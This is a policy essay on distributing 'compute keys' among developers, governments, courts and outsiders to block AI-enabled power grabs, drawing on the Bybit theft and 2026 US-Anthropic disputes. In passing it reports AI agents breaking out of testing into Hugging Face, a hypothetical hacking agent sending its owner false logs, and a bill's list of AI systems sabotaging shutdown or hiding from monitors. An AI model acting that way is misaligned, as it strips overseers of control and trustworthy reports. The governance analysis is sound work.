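The theft from Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange, is the most expensive example so far of several keyholders being captured together. On February 21, 2025, Bybit employees approved what they thought was a routine transfer from an offline store of funds. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three of them had to sign. They all viewed and approved transfers through software from an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. North Korean hackers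 had broken into the computer of one of the supplier's developers and changed what the software displayed to Bybit's staff, but not to other customers. The signers saw the intended destination and approved the transfer, which sent about $1.5 billion to the thieves. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft to that date.

None of the signers was disloyal, and nobody stole their keys. Bybit (2025) stressed that investigators had found no break-in to its own systems and that the attack had completely deceived the signers. This is a fair defense of Bybit's computers, but it also shows that secure keys gave little protection once the display was false. Three signatures were no safer than one because each signer was checking the same false information.

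The signers could have verified each transaction's details on a separate hardware device but signed without doing so, an analyst told Communications of the ACM for *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Bybit also used an AI system to look for suspicious withdrawals, but such systems struggle when a deceived employee approves a withdrawal that looks normal. The Wilson Center suggests that Bybit could have simulated each transfer before signing, read the raw transaction data instead of the display, or delayed large withdrawals long enough for someone to review them.

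All of these have equivalents for compute. Every keyholder would normally read the applicant's own description of a job, probably through the same software. At least some keyholders should be able to get the facts another way, for example from their own inspectors at the data center or from chips that report directly to them. A compulsory delay is also practical for a training run that will last months. But the Bybit signers' unused devices suggest that a second source helps little if checking it is optional and every request looks the same. A scheme could require some keyholders to submit what they found through their own source before their signatures count.

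### Shared beliefs and shared advisers

A common ideology is the hardest shared cause of capture to notice, because a plotter doesn't have to interfere with any of the keyholders and only needs to find an argument they already accept. Five AI safety researchers from five countries and five employers might still all believe that one particular developer must win the race. Five retired officials might all defer when they hear the phrase "national security".

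Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, connected this problem to free speech. In Dietrich and List's summary of the work, votes come to depend on a few dominant schools of thought where speech is restricted. The majority vote of a large jury still tends toward the right answer if the votes are not too highly correlated. But keyholders have less room for error, because there are few of them and their mistakes are not spread randomly over requests. A plotter will choose the request that keyholders of the same school of thought are worst at judging.

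An AI adviser that all the keyholders use would resemble what jury theorists call an "opinion leader", whom each voter copies with some probability. Suppose the adviser misjudges one dangerous request in ten, as does each of five keyholders when thinking alone, and each keyholder follows the adviser half the time. Each keyholder still misjudges one dangerous request in ten, but the chance that at least three of them approve the same one rises from 0.9% to 6.0%.

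With nine keyholders and a threshold of five, the figure is 6.2%, slightly worse than with five keyholders. When the adviser is wrong, each keyholder has a 55% chance of being wrong too, and Condorcet's theorem then implies that a larger group is more likely to err. Having keyholders record their own view before they read the adviser's would probably help more than using advisers from different developers, which might share some blind spots if their models learned from similar data.

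### Six questions to ask about each keyholder

Designers can look for shared causes by asking who appoints, pays, informs and equips each keyholder, and who can dismiss or jail them. If the answer to any one of these questions is the same for enough keyholders to meet the threshold, that person or institution may be able to capture the whole scheme.

Suppose that in Set A the head of government appoints the regulator and the judges, can dismiss the regulator, and has authority over prosecutors. The developer hires the auditor and describes every compute job, and one manufacturer supplies all the signing devices. In the table, the keys that the head of government can reach include the executive's own key, and those that the developer can reach include the developer's own.

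| Question | Who reaches the most keys | Keys reached |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Head of government | 3 |
| Who pays them? | Treasury | 3 |
| Who informs them? | Developer | 5 |
| Who equips them? | Device manufacturer | 5 |
| Who can dismiss them? | Head of government | 2 |
| Who can jail them? | Head of government, through prosecutors | 5 |

Only dismissal stays below the threshold of three. Replacing the regulator and the auditor with a foreign ally and a citizens' panel, as in Set B, would also bring appointment down to two, if someone else chose the citizens. The change would do nothing about the developer's descriptions or the manufacturer's devices.

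The answers also have to be combined to show how many keys each person can reach. Someone who appoints two keyholders and pays a third can reach three keys, although no single question reveals it. The names should be traced back to whoever is actually in control, since two foundations may have the same donor. Ronin's experience suggests also asking who else can sign in a keyholder's place, and repeating the exercise regularly, because a permission that was reasonable in November gave attackers access the following March.

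A high number is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove capture. For example, the treasury pays judges everywhere, and where the law fixes their salaries, this gives a minister little power over them. It is more useful to know how quickly someone could use the connection to apply pressure, and whether anyone would notice.

Some of these problems are much easier to fix than others. Buying signing devices from three manufacturers costs money and adds some maintenance. Hiring independent inspectors costs more, and the developer may resist to protect its secrets. The power to jail keyholders is the hardest to address, because it requires giving a key to someone outside the country, who may have interests of their own.

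### When keyholders share too little

Keyholders with little in common may also agree less often. Suppose five keyholders each approve a harmless job 90% of the time, independently of one another. A rule requiring three approvals then lets 99% of harmless jobs through. If their interests and outlooks differ so much that each approves only 60% of the time, 68% of harmless jobs get through, or 34% if the rule requires four approvals. Developers would not put up with so many refusals for long, and a government would have a popular excuse for abolishing the scheme.

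Designers who look for variety may also accept weaker keyholders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a notorious problem in designing committees, because a less competent member lowers the average competence but adds a vote that can correct the others' mistakes. Either effect can be larger. If three keyholders would each wrongly approve a dangerous request 10% of the time, and two signatures are needed, the group fails in 2.8% of cases. If two fully independent newcomers join who would each be fooled 40% of the time, and the threshold rises to three, the group fails in 5.7% of cases. A citizen or a small allied state adds protection only with enough staff and technical help to be reasonably hard to fool, and that help must not all come from the same source.

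Discussion can offset some of the drawbacks of diversity, because keyholders with different sources have more to tell each other and each ends up better informed. But discussion also makes them more alike, and a false report that reached one of them may spread to all five. This is a good reason for them to write down a first opinion before they talk.

How bad the deadlock gets depends on what the keyholders disagree about. Jury theorems assume that there is a correct answer and that everyone is trying to find it. If one keyholder is asking whether a job would help someone seize power, another whether it is good for the climate, and a third whether it gives a rival company an advantage, their refusals do not correct each other's mistakes. Keyholders can differ in nationality, employer, training and political views and still work from the same short list of grounds for refusal. But that list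 would itself be a shared weakness, because a plotter could use any loophole in it to get past every keyholder. To guard against this, keyholders would need some freedom to refuse for reasons not on the list, which would cause a little more deadlock.

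## Should the developer and its host government hold keys?

The two sample groups of keyholders, Set A and Set B, both include the developer and the head of government's office. Either would be hard to leave out, because the developer knows its AI system best and no other party has the government's legal powers or its mandate from voters. But they are also the two parties most likely to attempt a power grab, and each can pressure the other to sign.

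### What each would bring

The developer's staff run the cluster, so they have the best chance of noticing that a job doesn't match its description. They may still need time to understand what they see. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorized traffic from AI agents under test in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Outsiders with less access would probably have taken longer. A developer can also turn down a powerful customer. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance, and the dispute is still before the courts.

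A government can compel testimony, search a data center and arrest the people running it, and its intelligence services may hear of a plot first. Voters can also replace the government, at least while elections still work. Some developers want the government to have power over them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June 2026 essay that it should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found the model's risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out.

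### Two keys that may count as one

A keyholder who wants a job to run will sign for it, so neither the developer's key nor the government's protects against its own holder. Each key helps only when someone else makes the request, so the keys' value depends largely on whether the company could refuse its own government and whether the government would refuse the company.

The government has more ways to apply pressure, since it can cancel contracts, withhold export licenses and open investigations. The company has leverage because the government needs it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments regulate companies they also rely on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

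The U.S. government has already tried to reduce this dependence. On June 5, 2026, it issued NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a provision requiring security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the agencies depend on for their missions. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A military has good reasons to want this, because a supplier that can switch off its systems in wartime is also a danger. But a developer's key to military compute would give the company the power that the memorandum rules out. A developer could probably hold a key to its own commercial clusters much more easily than to the government's AI, where its refusal might matter most.

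### How an order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

A week after the memorandum, the government stopped two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, essentially its restricted model Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had given officials a preview and worked with them to reduce the risks.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

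Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours, although the letter did not order a worldwide shutdown. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it could exclude foreigners with certainty only by cutting off all users. It left its older models running.

The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that bypassing the safeguards made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

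The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government was therefore relying on a company with its own interests, and the public had to choose between that account and one from a developer whose product was at stake. Independent keyholders would have needed their own testers to know which account to believe.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court. It also changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, which would presumably allow it to carry out a similar order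 in future without cutting off Americans.

The episode was a dispute about safety and perhaps politics, with no sign that either side was attempting a power grab. But it shows how fast a government can stop a developer's work and how hard it can be to judge its motive. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the order could have come from real concern about safety or from a wish to crush a company the administration disliked.

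### Did the law allow it?

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers under a 2018 law. These rules cover "technology" as well as physical goods, and treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can immediately impose a license requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation required for a new regulation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

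Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible, but its strength depends on what the government says Anthropic was exporting. He considers three possibilities.

The model's weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, since they stay on Anthropic's servers. Controlling the weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, and could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the alleged flaw.

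The government could instead argue that certain answers are exports. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and software for cyberattacks can be a controlled item. That definition might cover an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack, but it would not obviously cover a model's other answers.

The broadest claim is that any foreign use of the model counts as an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to such remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. Rozenshtein thinks the department would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak, which was the point in dispute.

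No court settled these questions before the government lifted the controls, although Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access. A company that can get its product back by negotiating has little reason to spend months in court, so the limits of a power like this can stay untested for a long time.

### A voluntary review that is hard to refuse

Ten days before the letter, on June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a review of advanced models before their release. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days, mainly so it can look for dangerous cyber abilities. The order says that participation is voluntary and that nothing in it requires a license or permit.

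Critics call it a licensing system anyway. Even before the Anthropic letter, Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) had argued that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. After June 12, every developer knew what a dispute with the government might lead to. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, confirmed on June 26 that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed some things outsiders still did not know, including which models the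 framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The critics are right about the pressure, but the arrangement lacks one of the main protections of a license, which is that the authority that granted it normally needs a reason to take it away. Anthropic had shown Fable to the government in advance and still lost it within days of the release. A key scheme could easily repeat this mistake if one keyholder can cancel an approval that several have given. The earlier signatures would then give the developer little protection, and it would have a strong reason to keep that keyholder happy.

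Early review also gives officials up to a month with a model that almost nobody else can use, a limited form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. A month is probably too short to matter much now, but it could be enough for a plot if AI were improving several times faster.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the U.S. government an explicit power to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to use the power after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. All three serve the same president, and the two consulted officials could not block an order.

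The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers only operators that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and maintain the ability to shut their systems down.

The Secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. The bill lists four kinds:

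- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The response would have to be proportionate and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The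 Secretary would have to report to Congress.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Frazier and Klaassen found three things unclear in kill-switch plans, and this bill settles one of them, which is who decides. It is vaguer about what to shut off, because it lists possible measures but gives little guidance beyond proportionality on choosing among them. It is vaguer still about the grounds for acting, since "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer", read literally, could describe many ordinary malfunctions. A Secretary who wanted to stop a particular company could probably find an incident that qualifies.

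The definitions can also be too narrow. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill exempts structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties.

The bill largely doesn't cover power grabs, so Congress would have to write a different law to deal with them. If the head of a company uses an AI system to help seize power, the system is behaving as intended, so the Secretary could act only if it also hid from monitoring or resisted a shutdown. The bill would not cover any AI system that a government built and kept for its own use.

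### One vote and a separate veto

If the U.S. government held one key of five, it would have one vote on starting a job, but the June letter suggests that it could still stop the job after losing the vote. The developer can also block a job, by declining to submit it or by switching off its own machines. Since neither needs a key to block a job in ordinary times, a key would add only the power to vote for one.

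A key is useful when someone ignores the law. Anthropic obeyed a letter, but a company chief attempting a coup would not. If the chips could not run without the government's signature, the government could stop that chief without anyone's cooperation. Similarly, a developer's key could stop soldiers who had occupied a data center, provided they could not force an employee to sign.

A government can also use the power to stop models to get approvals. If a president wanted to run a model without safeguards and the developer refused to sign, the president could suspend the developer's commercial models until it signed. There are no reports that this happened in June, but Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to settle quickly, and many companies would rather sign than go weeks without their best product.

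Designers can allow for this in the approval rule. In the table below, the developer, the government and three outsiders hold keys under every rule except the last, which gives keys only to the outsiders.

| Approval rule | Outsiders that the developer or the government needs if the other refuses | Outsiders needed if the two act together | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of the five | 2 | 1 | Nobody |
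| Any three, but the developer and the government count as one | 2 | 2 | Nobody |
| Both the developer and the government, plus two outsiders | Cannot run the job | 2 | Developer or government |
| Any two outsiders, with no key for the developer or the government | 2 | 2 | Nobody |

The first rule is the weakest, because once the developer and the government agree, or one forces the other, they need only one outsider. Requiring both signatures gives the best protection against one of them acting alone, but only if the other can resist pressure to sign. It also lets the government withhold a signature, which is harder to challenge than the orders it has to issue now, which a court might overturn.

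Counting the developer and its host government as one looks safer after June 2026, because it allows for the possibility that one controls the other. It has an advantage over giving them no keys, because two corrupt outsiders could not run a job without a third signature. The main drawback is that a developer's honest refusal can no longer stop a job that the government and two outsiders want to run.

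None of these rules limits the government's separate power to stop work. A legislature would have to change the law to make the government share that power too. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a rule that would suit this purpose, though they propose it for a supervisor inside an AI company. It allows a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could still have acted on the evening of June 12, but it would have needed an independent body's agreement to keep the models restricted for 18 days.

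### When the government is the user

A government may also be the customer whose request the keyholders have to judge. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies AI and concentrated power, covers military, intelligence, surveillance and police work, where the state has exclusive powers. The existing checks there are weak, and some depend on people refusing orders, which AI systems that replaced them might not do. In 2024, for example, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse.

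Companies are badly placed to fill the gap. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid them to retain data, so a developer may have no record of what officials asked its model to do. Much of the work is also secret. The main argument for giving the developer a key therefore fails when the state is the user, because it assumes the developer knows what its system is doing. A developer could still check a model's safeguards before handing it over and refuse to supply a model without them, but it could not honestly vouch for how officials use the model afterwards.

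Forethought would therefore give more of the oversight to legislatures and other public bodies. Agencies would have to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behavior to a congressional committee or to a court that already handles secret surveillance cases. Congress's auditors would get more capacity to examine AI in national security, and whistleblowers could take classified concerns to lawmakers. Forethought thinks the United States could do some of this soon, because Congress has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year and can add provisions to them.

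In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and officials could withdraw it at any time. The proposals for these weapons include limiting how much force one person can command and requiring several people to authorize certain uses. This would put keys on the weapons as well as on the compute, so there would still be a check on a president who already has obedient robots that run on their own chips, which compute keys don't cover.

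Forethought accepts that rules like these could slow the government's adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce capability only a little. Logging probably qualifies. Requiring several approvals in the middle of a battle may not, although a rule that applied only to using the weapons at home would reduce capability much less.

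The hardest case is a project that the state and a company run together. The developer and the government might then have the same leadership, and their two keys would in effect be one under any rules. Forethought expects that a crisis would prompt such a project and that officials would use whatever plan was available. It wants someone to prepare a plan now that includes a governing board drawn from several groups, compulsory outside audits, expiry dates, and guarantees that no single company controls the whole system.

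### Who should sign for the company

If the developer is given a key, someone must decide which person at the company holds it. The chief executive is the obvious choice, but is also the person inside the company most likely to attempt a power grab. A board can formally overrule the chief executive, but may be unable to enforce its decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

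Rosenbacke and colleagues would require the company to name one person with the authority to make each important decision, and to record who objected beforehand and what they said. The objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. They also want proof that someone has used the power to stop work, or tested it while outsiders watched, because otherwise nobody knows whether the power is real. For compute keys, this would mean occasional drills in which the keyholder refuses a job and outsiders check that the chips stay idle.

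They would add a supervisor who works inside the company but does not report to its chief executive. The supervisor's team would have the same access as employees and would be funded by a pool that all participating developers contribute to, so that no company pays its own overseers. The team could stop a short, published list of actions, which are starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The power to stop training runs is already close to holding a compute key.

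In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and OpenAI made the same commitment. But as far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can tell, no developer has said who outside the company could stop anything. They would judge a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

The company's single key could require two signatures, one from the executive responsible for the job and one from the supervisor. A chief executive who controlled the first signature would still need the supervisor's. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend two keys for decisions to let an AI system run faster than people can respond, and it seems reasonable to extend this to large compute jobs. The supervisor must not hold any of the scheme's other keys, and each signer would need a deputy.

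This part of the proposal is untested. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors, but offer them as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the paper's authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

The supervisor's power would at first rest on a contract, which the paper acknowledges is a weak basis. A company facing a stop that could set it back years might withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country. The paper argues that lasting oversight will need a law with licensing and penalties. But the host government would then enforce the check inside the company, and a head of government who wanted the developer's key might start by replacing the people who enforce that law.

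## Can courts and legislatures hold a key against their own government?

A government could divide control of its key among its branches. Most democracies already separate the executive, which commands the police, from the judges who decide whether a search is legal and the lawmakers who write the rules. Under a similar division, a president could ask for a job to run, but a judge or members of the legislature would also have to sign.

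How the branches hold their keys matters. The table covers a case with five keys and a threshold of three, where the developer and outsiders hold all the keys that the executive and the court do not.

| Arrangement | Other keys the executive needs if the court refuses | Other keys it needs if the court signs |
|---|---|---|
| The executive has a key and the court has none | 2 | 2 |
| The executive and the court have one key each | 2 | 1 |
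| The executive and the court share one key that needs both signatures | 3 | 2 |

Giving the court its own key can make a power grab easier, because an executive that captures the court gains a second key. This doesn't happen if the executive and the court share one key that works only when both agree. Capturing the court then gives the executive no more power than it would have if judges had no role, and an honest court can keep the executive from using the key. The judge can't halt the cluster alone, because three keyholders must refuse a job to block it. For the same reason, an honest judge can't stop a job that the developer and two outsiders approve.

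### A warrant for compute

The warrant is the obvious model for a judge's key. Officials ask a judge before they act, and the judge checks the request against a legal standard. National security surveillance is the closest case, because the hearing is secret and the target has no lawyer present. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides these requests. Congress created it in 1978.

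Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp. The Washington Times (2018) reported that it had rejected only 21 applications in the roughly 40 years before 2017. In 2017 it denied 26 in full and 50 in part. Some of the increase may come from a change in counting, because the two ways to count give very different results.

The government must normally send the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. It may change or withdraw the proposal in response to the judges' questions before it files a final version. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance, modifying eight of them. But the judges changed or refused 39% of the 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches. They granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three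 in full.

James Boasberg, a former FISA court judge, denies that the court was a rubber stamp. In Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*, he says that judges required changes to about one application in five. For example, they would ask how the government knew that the target, and not his wife, would be using a computer.

The 2025 figures support Boasberg, but they don't show whether the changes were important or how many bad requests got through. A judge who hears only one side can ask for more detail and still not know what the applicant has left out. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications the court had approved to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

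A compute court would have the same weakness, so it would need someone with a security clearance to argue against each government request. The surveillance court can already appoint outside advisers, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* covers those appointments. For compute, an opponent should probably appear in every case and have their own inspectors at the data center. The workload looks manageable, since the surveillance court handles about five proposals a week and a compute court would mostly judge large training runs and new configurations.

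Two features of surveillance law would be dangerous to copy. In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance and apply to the court up to seven days later. Seven days with unrestricted AI might be enough for a coup. The government can also get information without asking this court. In 2025 the FBI made about 29,200 requests through national security letters, which demand certain customer records and need no judge's approval. A judge's key would protect only against jobs for which the law, and preferably the chips, required it.

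Judges would also need a standard to apply. In surveillance cases, they ask whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is working for a foreign power. No comparable test exists for compute. Whether a computing job could help someone seize power is too vague a question for a judge. A law could instead require judges to consider whether the model will refuse illegal orders and whether one official alone controls its instructions. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies would need new authority from Congress before they could license frontier AI. They expect courts to accept a licensing system, but worry that agencies' procedures may be too slow for AI.

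### One blacklisting, two courts

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how judges react when the government says an AI decision concerns national security. Defense agencies had used the company's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

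Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her final ruling came on August 27 in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

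Much of her evidence concerned how the Pentagon reached its decision. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The memo's author, Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim because the company has no access to the model once it is on military systems. The day after the designation became final, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

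The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court upheld the designation under a 2018 procurement law by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused those military uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

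Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November.

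### How far judges defer

The two courts applied different laws, so both could in principle be right. But they also differed in how willing they were to question the government's judgment. Lin wrote that even with maximum deference she could find no basis for suspecting sabotage. At the hearing in Washington, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Trump appointed both, but a Republican president also appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, so party alone doesn't explain the result.

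The same appeals judges had refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes their reasoning, which weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". This is worrying for anyone who wants a judge to hold a key, because a leader planning a power grab would have good reason to describe the job as urgent military work and might be able to point to a real war.

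A judge's key would help here because a job could not start if the judge did nothing, whereas in April judicial inaction left the designation in force. The key would also restrain a government that ignored rulings, though this one obeyed Lin's first injunction for more than five months. But neither advantage would matter with a deferential judge, who would simply sign.

The case also shows why secrecy is a problem. Lin could check the official explanation against events because the government filed its whole record publicly and Anthropic was there to supply Michael's email. At a secret hearing with only the government present, she might have seen just the four-page memo.

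The dispute also raises a legal problem for key schemes. Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and so made the company a supply-chain risk. Lin rejected the argument, but the appeals court accepted the company's refusal as a reasonable ground for excluding it under the other law. A compute key is much more literally an operational veto, so if a company gave outsiders keys by contract, the Pentagon could treat the arrangement as a reason to stop buying from it. Keys over government work would therefore need to come from a law that binds the Pentagon, and a president might veto such a law.

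### Why a court is slow to stop anything

The Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system whose operator had lost control of it. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts.

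They describe increasingly drastic steps. The developer or operator can monitor the system, revoke its credentials or shut down the model. If that fails, the data center's operator can shut down the building. A court can order an unwilling operator to do so, but this takes time. Cutting the network connection requires applying untested or ill-suited laws to many private companies. Cutting the power may not work, since backup generation kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

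In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. The AI agent breaks into a few hundred organizations while sending its owner false logs. The developer has no control over this version, and officials seeking an order would first have to convince a judge that something was wrong. The system in the example is deliberately only moderately dangerous, because in a much worse emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

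Colgan and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse by people, since a misused system has an owner whom officials can order to act. That is why the Commerce Department could stop two of Anthropic's models within hours in June. But in a power grab, the owner may be the plotter, who gains from every day lawyers argue over a shutdown. If running the compute required a judge's key, the delay would fall on the applicants instead, including honest ones. Waiting a week matters little before a training run of several months, but it could be disastrous during a cyberattack.

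The Great American AI Act, which Congress is considering, would give courts a more definite role. Licensed private organizations would test the most powerful models. If they found one too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its deployment, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) by Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop this model of private verification. Including the states is useful because a president can't dismiss their attorneys general. But a court couldn't act until an attorney general asked it to, and the power wouldn't cover an AI system that a government keeps for its own use, because it applies to products a company wants to release.

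### Lawmakers with keys

Members of a legislative committee could hold keys alongside judges or in their place. They are elected, and some belong to the opposition. But in the United States, a committee's key over executive action would probably be unconstitutional. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overturn the executive's decisions in deportation cases, because Congress must act by passing a bill and sending it to the president. Other countries may have no such rule.

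In a parliamentary system, the government usually controls the majority through party loyalty, so it would have almost complete control of a key that the legislature uses by majority vote. Requiring the opposition's signature would fix this, but would also let the opposition block harmless work for political advantage. It would be safer to give the opposition one of several keys and set the threshold so that the other keys are enough to meet it.

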